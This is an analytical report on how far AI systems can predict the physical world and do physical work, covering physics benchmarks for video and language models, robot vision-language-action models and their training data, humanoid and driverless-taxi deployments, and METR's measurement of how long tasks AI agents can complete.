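Language models learn physics mostly as a side effect of predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict the next word well is "learning a world model", because the text depends on the world it describes. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Both remarks appear in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

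LeCun supported his view in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman by comparing how much data children and language models learn from. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which about 10^15 bytes have reached the brain through the eyes. That is about 50 times the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large language model. Raw bytes are a crude measure, though, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier, whereas the people who wrote the text had already picked out what mattered.

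Developers no longer train the leading language models on language alone, but also on images and often on video. The models' success on physical tests therefore doesn't refute what LeCun and Browning wrote, though it counts against the stronger claim that systems built around language can't learn to judge physical events.

AI systems can solve written physics problems far beyond a child's ability. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 35.7%, on a set of 71 research-level physics problems called CritPt, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. But AI systems do much worse than people on MindCube, which tests the ability to work out how a scene would look from another position, including the parts out of sight. People score about 95%, and Epoch AI describes frontier models as "far lower".

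### Telling possible from impossible events

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them an impossible event, such as a ball passing through a wall, and measuring whether they stare at it longer than at a possible one. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test to AI with 1,416 computer-generated videos. The videos cover four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move without jumps, and cannot pass through one another.

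The clips come in sets of four. In one set a ball rolls along a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes course or continues straight. Going straight is normal without the brick and impossible with it, so a model can't tell whether a clip is possible from the ball's path alone. Researchers ask a language model whether each clip is plausible. For a model that predicts video, they use prediction error as a measure of surprise and check whether it is higher for the impossible clip.

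Guessing would score 50%. People scored 96% on the main set and 92% on a harder set whose answers the researchers kept private, though these figures combine three people's votes on each clip. In 2025 the best language model on the main set, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 58%.

The best language models have since closed about half of the gap with human performance, in little more than a year. GPT-6 Astra scores 77.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.6% on a public dashboard that Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite. The two scores are comparable because the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that compiles the dashboard, runs every model itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

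The models that predict embeddings have not improved. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested several versions of V-JEPA 2 and their own models, and all of them scored within the range expected from coin flips. This weakens the case for LeCun's approach, because the test measures the kind of understanding that JEPA training was meant to supply. The comparison isn't quite fair, since AVJ-WM has just under a billion weights and the commercial models are probably far larger. General knowledge also helps more with judging a finished clip than with choosing an action.

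JEPA models' scores had looked much better on the original IntPhys test, but Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a flaw in its impossible clips. The test's makers had joined the start of one computer-generated clip to the end of another, and the faint graininess of the image changed at the join. A simple detector that checked only for this change identified the impossible clip 99.8% of the time. After the researchers removed the flaw, V-JEPA 2.1 dropped from 92% to 65% and AVJ-WM from 99% to 71%.

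Their own test, IntPhys-X, requires a model to combine sight and sound. In its easier half, the model might see a drum struck and have to choose the matching sound. People average 95%, while Gemini 4 Argon and the researchers' best model both score about 65%. Part of the gap may come from sparse video, since some models receive only two to five frames a second and people also do worse at that rate.

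The harder half includes a version of the shell game. The model first learns from examples which sound goes with which movement of three cups, then has to work out from sounds alone where the ball ends up. People get this right 84% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon scored 51%, and neither it nor any of the other models did significantly better than chance. The models can match one sound to one event, but this task requires them to track a hidden state through several actions, which is the main purpose of a world model.

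### Continuing a real experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test that compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments involving falling, flowing, melting, reflection and magnetism. A video generator gets the start of each recording and has to produce the next five seconds. The score depends on whether movement happens in the right places, at the right times and in the right amounts, and on how closely the images match. Real experiments vary from run to run, so the researchers filmed each one twice. A score of 100 means that a generated clip matches the first take as well as the second take does.

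In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) corrected problems in more than half of the test's samples. Some prompts described the wrong event or left out information a person would need to predict what happens. With clearer prompts and cleaner recordings, six generators scored between 25 and 35 points in spring 2026. With the old prompts, Sora 2 had scored 41 in October 2025 but only 16 in April 2026. This means the service had changed, and a single score can reflect a particular release more than the method.

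The corrected test still underrates the generators somewhat, because it marks down clips that show a different but equally possible outcome. It also doesn't cover the newest models. In November 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ranked 16 video generators on 1,113 of its own questions, and the best, Kling 4.0, scored 53, according to 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026). The academy listed physical laws and cause and effect among the models' remaining weaknesses.

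### Physical law or interpolation

A model can make good predictions by learning something like a law or by interpolating between similar cases it has seen. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves the term "physical world model" for systems that simulate "according to intrinsic physical laws", whereas LeCun's definition requires only that the predictions be right.

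Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video generators learn physical laws or imitate their training examples. They trained generators from scratch on simple simulated scenes in which objects glide, collide and fall. The predictions were almost perfect on new clips within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data. Predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved with more data and larger models. Outside the training range the generators failed, and larger models didn't help. They tended to imitate the closest training example, matching it by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. Colour doesn't affect how the objects move, so this suggests the generators hadn't learned the laws of motion.

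Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), took a model that predicted planetary orbits accurately and asked whether it had learned gravity. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers gave the model a small number of examples of this force and looked at how it filled in the rest. If its knowledge of orbits rested on gravity, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, when they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a nonsensical law.

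Both experiments used small models with narrow training, and commercial models are trained on far more data. Broader training leaves fewer situations that are new to a model, but a model that interpolates between its training examples still hasn't learned the physical law behind them. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a hint of this in Gemini 4 Argon, which matched objects to sounds by material 79% of the time in real recordings but only 59% of the time in otherwise identical artificial clips. They suspect that the model has memorized how familiar objects usually sound.

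Other evidence suggests that video models do learn some physics. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal activity to see what information it contains. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes on video generators and other video models distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips with 55% to 68% accuracy. Probes on the generators' compressed input stayed at chance, so the information must have come from the networks' own processing. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 on the same kind of question. These scores are above chance but far from showing a dependable grasp of solidity.

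People may not use exact laws either. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a well-known account in which people predict physical events by running a rough simulation in their heads. A heating engineer turning a nut doesn't calculate torque. She probably relies on something between Newton's equations and a memory of similar nuts, and a machine could be useful with something equally approximate. A language model also has an option she lacks, since it can write out the relevant law and run a program that applies it, if someone can measure the inputs.

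### How much of this work requires

For a task that varies within known limits, interpolation may well be enough. A model that predicts orbits accurately could schedule a telescope even if it implied the wrong force law. Interpolation falls short on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues found that models whose guesses fit the underlying laws better also did better when trained for other tasks that depended on those laws. A machine that only interpolates needs examples of each new kind of situation, and explosive growth would require machines to cover a very wide range of tasks, including many that are rare or badly documented. Without general laws, physical work could still be automated, but each additional task would require more data.

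Each tenfold cut in an AI system's failure rate, such as from 10% to 1%, doubles the cost, according to speakers at a July 2026 forum of six Chinese developers (虎嗅网, *世界模型六小龙论坛*, 2026). On that estimate, going from one failure in ten to one in a thousand would only quadruple the cost, which many firms could afford. But these developers sell such systems, which gives them a reason to estimate low. The last failures also usually come from situations that the training data didn't include, so the true cost may rise faster.

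Some speakers also doubted that video could ever be enough. One was 90% confident that systems trained on video without other physical signals had a serious problem, and another expected touch to become the main difference between world models and video generators. For example, a video of a mechanic working on a corroded nut shows the spanner turning, but it doesn't record how hard she is pushing or the slight give she feels when she should stop.

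## From predicting the physical world to doing physical work

A heating engineer has to judge how far a nut will turn and then turn it. A machine that replaced her would need a body as well as the ability to predict, and it would have to work quickly and cheaply with few mistakes. By late 2026, driverless taxis did this at scale on city streets. Humanoid robots sold in the tens of thousands, but most of them performed for audiences, guided visitors or collected data.

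### From a camera image to a loosened nut

Suppose a robot has to loosen a corroded nut on a boiler. It must find the nut in a camera image, perhaps in bad light with a pipe in the way, and locate it to within a millimetre or so. Then it has to choose an action, such as turning the nut, oiling it or leaving it alone. A controller converts that choice into motor commands and corrects them many times a second as the arm bends or overshoots. Sensors in the fingers should register when the nut starts to loosen. The hand has to be strong enough to hold a spanner and slim enough to fit behind the boiler.

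Other requirements have little to do with skill. A robot strong enough to free a seized nut can also break a child's finger, so it has to notice people and stop in time. Someone also has to charge it, clean its cameras and replace worn parts. As in Kremer's O-ring theory, one weak step can spoil the whole repair. Better language models mainly help the robot recognise the nut and decide what to do about it, but they don't make its hands stronger or its batteries last longer.

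### How robot models produce movements

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 89 works, developers take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further to output movements. In simplified form, the model computes

(a_t, a_(t+1), …, a_(t+H−1)) = π(I_t, ℓ, q_t),

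where I_t is what the cameras show at time t, ℓ is the instruction, q_t is the position of the robot's joints, and π is what the model learns. The output is a chunk of H movements. Planning in chunks reduces the build-up of errors because the model makes fewer separate decisions. The drawback is that the robot may react late if something slips in the middle of a chunk.

Google's RT-2, which introduced this approach in 2023, generated movements as if they were words, at one to three commands a second. Most leading models now start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth series of movements, called a chunk, much as video generators make clips. One of them, π0 (pi-zero), computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds on a single graphics card and can send the motors up to 50 commands a second. Many larger models are slower, so robots used to pause between chunks. Newer software computes the next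 chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

The models usually receive images, an instruction and joint positions, but no information about touch, which matters when working on the nut. Most also use only current inputs, so a robot that had already oiled the nut might oil it again. Giving a model a long history takes a lot of computation, and the model may learn to rely on coincidences in that history that are irrelevant to the right action.

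Training usually begins with demonstrations. A person remotely guides a robot through a task such as folding a towel while the system records camera images and motor positions. Developers then adjust the model's weights until it produces similar movements from similar images. ACT, a method from 2023, learned delicate two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations per task. General models need much more data. For example, π0 used about 10,000 hours of recordings.

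Copying people teaches a robot little about recovering from its own mistakes, so developers also have it practice, using reinforcement learning. In a method called RECAP, a second network scores each action by how much better or worse it turned out than expected. Kadam and Parsa report results for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's output per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

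A robot can also practise with feedback from a world model. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested this with a real robot on four simple tasks, including handling a cup and pushing a block into position. Practice raised the average success rate from 43% to 75%. A version of π0.5, the successor to π0, reached 61%. VLA-JEPA, which uses LeCun's approach of predicting embeddings, reached 9%, although the developers of a competing method ran this comparison.

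Some systems keep improving while in use. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot arm that put fruit in bowls and on plates did slightly worse than π0.5 at first, then overtook it as it gained experience. It also improved at putting a red pepper into a metal pot, although its training had included neither object.

### A hundred thousand years of missing data

Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot demonstrations he knew of would take about one year to watch. Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who cofounded the parcel-sorting robot company Ambi Robotics, argues that robots cannot simply copy the success of chatbots, because nobody has recorded hand movements on anything like the scale of the written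 web.

The gap has narrowed only a little since then. LingBot-VLA, a model from January 2026, was trained on about 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of robot data. Its performance rose steadily as its developers increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, which suggests that more data would help further. But robot data would still have to grow more than 40,000-fold to match Goldberg's figure for text and images.

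That comparison probably exaggerates how much data robots need. A four-year-old can already dress and pour a drink, after fewer waking hours, by LeCun's estimate, than LingBot-VLA's training set contains. Children have a sense of touch and brains that evolution has prepared for the task, but they show that 100,000 years of experience isn't physically necessary. Robot models also start with some knowledge from the web, although this may not help much with movement. In tests that removed different kinds of training data from π0.5, data from other robots and environments mattered for work in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

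Developers have three main ways to get more data. Simulation is the cheapest, and Qwen-VLA used 7.2 million simulated attempts. Goldberg says simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on microscopic roughness and tiny deformations that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

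Human video is another source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but a flat image does not show exactly where each finger moved in three dimensions, and he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. NVIDIA still trained GR00T N1.7 on 20,000 hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, and it reports that the model generalises better than the previous version.

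Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow tasks and recording what they do. Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and collected 22 years' worth of data, far more than the largest set of demonstrations. Waymo's taxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver, or about 2,000 years of driving at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour.

A large fleet could therefore close the gap fairly quickly. If 38,000 humanoids, about as many as manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026, each worked eight hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of data in about eight years. But they would learn very little from repeating the same dance routine for all that time. Robots need data from varied work to become useful, and no one will employ them on varied work until they are useful.

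### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that abstract thought seems hard to us only because evolution has refined it for perhaps 100,000 years, compared with hundreds of millions for perception and movement.

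The observation has held up fairly well. AI systems now solve research-level physics problems, but the best method in *Achieve What You Imagined* pushed a block into position in less than half of its attempts. Moravec's explanation fits the evidence less well. It implies that walking should be harder for robots than using tools, because walking is far older. But robots can walk and do backflips, and they still struggle with tasks that need skilled hands.

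Differences in the supply of good practice explain this pattern better. Simulators can model a walking robot accurately enough for it to practise millions of times, and developers of reasoning models have vast amounts of text and many problems with answers a computer can check. Nobody has an equally cheap and accurate source of practice at handling objects. If this is the main reason, AI systems could catch up in physical skill once developers have spent the money and time to collect the data.

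### Demonstrations and working robots

High scores in simulation are weak evidence of how well a robot will work in a real building. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports success in 97.6% of 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. A robot running π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that its developers had not used in training. This showed that a robot could do such work, but an employer or householder would also need to know how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how many hours it runs before it needs help.

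Factory trials come closer to measuring this. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) describes one in which a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. It also cut the time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. The result is impressive, but the trial was short. A robot that failed on average once in 760 attempts would still have a 5% chance of completing it without an error.

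Small differences in reliability greatly affect how much labour a robot saves. The table assumes a robot that does 280 tasks an hour, about the pace of that trial, and a person who takes one minute to fix each failure.

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Robots one person could attend |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51 seconds | fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 2 |
| 98% | 11 minutes | 10 |
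| 99.9% | 3.6 hours | about 210 |

The robot would need more than one full-time attendant at a 75% success rate, but almost none of the labour would remain at 99.9%. Many firms would need a higher rate than the table suggests, because failures can also damage goods or stop a production line.

The best-documented humanoid at work is Agility Robotics' Digit. It moves plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility reports about 98% accuracy while the robot is on task, and more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers. It doesn't publish how often people step in or how many totes each robot moves in an hour. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, and the companies say the robots there have moved over 100,000 totes since 2024. Over two years, that would be about 140 a day for the whole site, which a person moving one tote a minute could match in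 under two and a half hours. The real pace may be higher, because the companies have repeated that round number without updating it.

Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was only $174,362, and GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids. GXO still plans to use up to 1,000 robots from another maker, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

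Agility also has a signed order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 of its next model, from a customer with ties to the company. Over the three-year contract, each robot would cost about $100,000 a year, or $17 an hour if it worked 16 hours a day all year, before the cost of any human help. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy report, projects a purchase price of $20,000 to $30,000 and running costs of about $2 an hour. At that price even a slow robot could undercut workers in rich countries, but the projection is based on modelled costs rather than a signed order.

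Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly. Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. By the end of September 2026, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That 2026 total is about one robot for every 90,000 workers in the world. Even if annual sales started at 50,000 and tripled every year, they would take nine years to approach a billion.

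Sources disagree about what the robots do. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) put over 60% of shipments in entertainment, research and data collection, 19% in service and guidance, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing. This would mean about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses, many of them probably for trials. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that a rival firm, SAG, counted more than 70% as industrial or commercial. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since a robot that greets shoppers is in commercial use without replacing a shop worker. Shipments are also a poor measure of automation, because a robot may go mostly unused after it is shipped.

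Robots that don't look like people also do physical work. Factories have long used conventional robot arms for welding and painting, and Ambi's machines sort parcels. These machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and sometimes need help from human operators, but that is good enough for a business because picking up a dropped parcel costs little.

### Waymo's seventeen years

Driving is the clearest case of AI taking over a skilled physical job. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger on public roads with no one else in the car, the project's first ride without a driver. In 2020, eleven years after the project began, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

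Waymo grew slowly at first. It reached its first million driverless miles in early 2023, with two collisions of the kind that drivers normally report to the police (Waymo, 2023). Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that they could reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 the figure was just over half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Extending the early growth curve would have overestimated weekly rides by at least a factor of two within a year.

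Waymo's cars have a strong safety record. Through June 2026 they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo produced these figures itself, but from crash reports it has to file with the government. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, though they did worse than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

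Freeways have been harder. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

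The 82% reduction is compatible with the ban because the human drivers in Waymo's comparison were not on freeways. The average is also a poor measure of how a car handles rare situations, since it could drive a million ordinary miles safely and still mishandle every line of cones it encountered.

More worryingly, Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that after its cars entered construction zones on 18 May, the company accepted restrictions and made corrections, but the cars kept entering such zones. Construction zones differ from one another, so a fix for some may not work for the next, as one would expect of a system that interpolates between familiar cases. Since all the cars run much the same software, a regulator also has reason to stop the whole fleet over a fault in a few, whereas one plumber's mistake is no reason to stop every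 plumber from working.

Remote staff still assist cars that get into difficulty, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service was "highly automated" rather than autonomous. But if one person could assist 20 cars, the service would still need far fewer people than taxis do.

Waymo shows that a machine can do a skilled physical job more safely than people, but driving suits machines better than most manual work. Roads have rules and markings, and a car can often stop when it can't interpret a situation. A car also has to avoid touching things, while a robot plumber would have to handle them with the right amount of force. But Waymo started before modern AI models existed. Later machines can build on models and methods that took years to develop, so other jobs need not take 17 years each.

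### How much work needs someone there

About half of American wages go to jobs that require physical presence. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of working conditions to identify jobs that people could do entirely from home. They excluded, for example, jobs in which most people work outdoors every day or operate vehicles. They found that 37% of jobs could be done at home and that these paid 46% of wages, leaving 54% for jobs that required someone to be there.

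Wages are about two thirds of GDP, so jobs that could be done at home account for 31% of GDP and other jobs for 36%. The 31% is close to the third of GDP that Jones and Tonetti assume for cognitive work. Both shares are approximate, and counting whole jobs overstates the physical part. A heating engineer has to be on site, for example, but she could write her invoices anywhere. The physical share is probably larger for the world as a whole, because Dingel and Neiman found that fewer jobs can be done at home in poorer countries.

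Some of this work may also be hard to automate for reasons other than skill. Understanding AI points out that people still pay a barista to operate a machine that makes excellent coffee, and that a small child needs affection as well as competent care. Such preferences could keep people employed, though a shortage of baristas would not stop anyone from building factories or power stations.

### Guided hands and simpler machines

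AI might get physical work done without skilled robots by directing unskilled people. A new recruit with a camera and an earpiece could show an AI model a boiler and follow the model's instructions, which would reduce the need for years of training. Displaced accountants could then start physical work much sooner. This makes it more plausible that unlimited cognitive work would bring the larger gains in output that depend on people changing jobs.

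The number of workers would still limit output. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed stock of machines and buildings, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 48% if the displaced workers moved to physical tasks. If guidance then made everyone twice as productive at those tasks, the gain would grow only to about 58%, because machines and buildings would have become the scarce input. An economy could build more of both, but it would still have a limited number of people to guide. Guidance is also least useful for tasks that depend most on feel. A recruit can be told through an earpiece to stop when the nut starts to give, but he has to feel that himself.

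Cheap special-purpose machines avoid the shortage of people. A dishwasher sprays hot water at a rack that someone has loaded, so it doesn't need the skilled hands that a person uses to hold and scrub a plate. Manufacturers could likewise fit expansion vessels with quick-release connectors so that nobody would have to loosen a nut. Goldberg similarly recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering and starting with tasks that vary little.

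This is a serious objection to the idea that explosive growth requires robots with human-like hands. But special-purpose machines have been replacing manual work for two centuries, and growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% a year for most of that time. Each machine covers only a few tasks and needs its own design. Old equipment also takes years to replace. If every boiler sold from next year had a quick-release connector and boilers lasted 15 years, engineers would still be working on corroded nuts in the early 2040s.

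## Why long and complex tasks fail, and how task length is measured

A robot that could loosen any nut might still not finish the repair, because it would also have to order the right part, come back when the part arrived, and notice if the pressure kept falling for some other reason. AI agents that work on computers have similar trouble with long jobs, though much less than they used to. In 2023 a leading model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. By November 2026 the best models succeeded about as often at tasks that take a working week. They were weaker at work that calls for judgement, and nobody had measured how long a task they could complete 99 times out of 100.

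### Length and complexity

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, does not count a batch of separate short tasks as one long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems, which METR treats as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could share them out. The same would apply to a heating engineer emailing forty customers about their annual service. The emails may take her as long as one repair, but if one goes to the wrong address, the other thirty-nine still arrive. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

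A boiler repair is more like the debugging. If the engineer gets the diagnosis wrong, her later work is wasted, even if she does it well. Her instructions may be vague, as when a customer asks her to "sort out the boiler" without saying whether he wants it patched or replaced. She may not learn until the next morning that the system still leaks. Nobody is there to point out her mistakes, so she has to notice them herself. Short tasks can have these features too. Asking for a pay rise takes ten minutes, but the right moment is hard to judge and there may be no second chance.

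### What checking does to the odds

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of success is then p^n, as in Kremer's O-ring theory. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Few real tasks are that unforgiving, because an agent can often notice a mistake and put it right. If it catches and repairs a share d of its mistakes before they do damage, its chance of success becomes

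(1 − (1−p)(1−d))^n.

The table shows the result for an agent that gets 99% of steps right at the first try.

| Mistakes caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many, so it can take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is probably how people complete year-long projects despite making mistakes every day.

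The formula overstates the chance of success because it treats every mistake as equally easy to notice. An engineer who misreads a gauge will probably catch the error when she looks again. But if she replaces the wrong part, her later checks will only confirm that she installed the new one correctly. Even a mistake she notices can be fixed only if the damage is reversible. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, but an engineer can't return a twisted pipe to its original state.

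If a reliable test at the end shows whether the work is right, an agent can start again after a failure, but it will often fail the same task again. If attempts were independent, five with a 37% chance each would give a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice they are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that when an AI system tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent attempts would have agreed in only about 60%.

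### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

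P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR adjusts h and β to fit the curve to the agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, h × (1/4)^(1/β). According to METR's (2026) analysis of its own modelling choices, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

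A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so 12 hours is closer to the time a new freelancer would need than to the time an employee who knows the code would need.

A 50% success rate is more useful when someone can quickly tell whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose a firm gives an agent a 40-hour task, and an employee spends an hour checking the result and does the whole task herself if it is wrong. At a 50% success rate she spends 21 hours per task on average, so the agent nearly doubles her output. At 80% she spends 9 hours, and at 99% only 1.4, which raises her output almost thirtyfold. But if checking takes more than 20 hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves her no time. Even a perfect agent could raise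 her output no more than fortyfold if she spent an hour on each check, so checking would become a bottleneck, like any other task that machines haven't taken over.

In a post on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the time horizon may also not halve the human work, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

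### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early data well. In it, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* suggests that this pattern may arise because a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. In this model, past success doesn't improve the odds of later success, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon that has completed 20 hours' worth of work still has only an even chance of completing the next 40.

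The same agent would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only at tasks of 35 minutes or less. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that measured 80% horizons were shorter, between a quarter and a sixth. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's figure.

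Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, so agents do worse than the simple model implies on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones. The revised model has one more number, κ (kappa):

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is lower. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of the horizon at high reliability. Every case in the table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the last row uses roughly the slope METR measured for Opus 4.6.

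| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| METR's curve (β = 0.6) | 4 hours | 1 minute |

None of the 99% figures is a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The 80% figures are also less reliable than they look. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and these failures make METR's curve flatter at every task length. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks therefore explain part of the gap between Ord's first model and the measurements.

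It is also unclear whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks would also make the failure rate fall over time. Suppose an agent starts 50 easy tasks, at which it fails 1% of the time per hour, and 50 hard ones, at which it fails 50% of the time per hour. In the first hour it fails at about a quarter of them. By the fifth hour it has failed at most of the hard ones, and the failure rate among the remaining tasks is down to 4%, although the agent's chance of failing at each task has not changed.

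METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could predict which tasks the model would always complete could hand those over entirely, without waiting for a model with a longer horizon. Such predictions are easier for work that comes up every week than for a one-off project.

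### A working week, with weaker judgement

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster recently. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update from METR, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. The tasks then became too easy, and by May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

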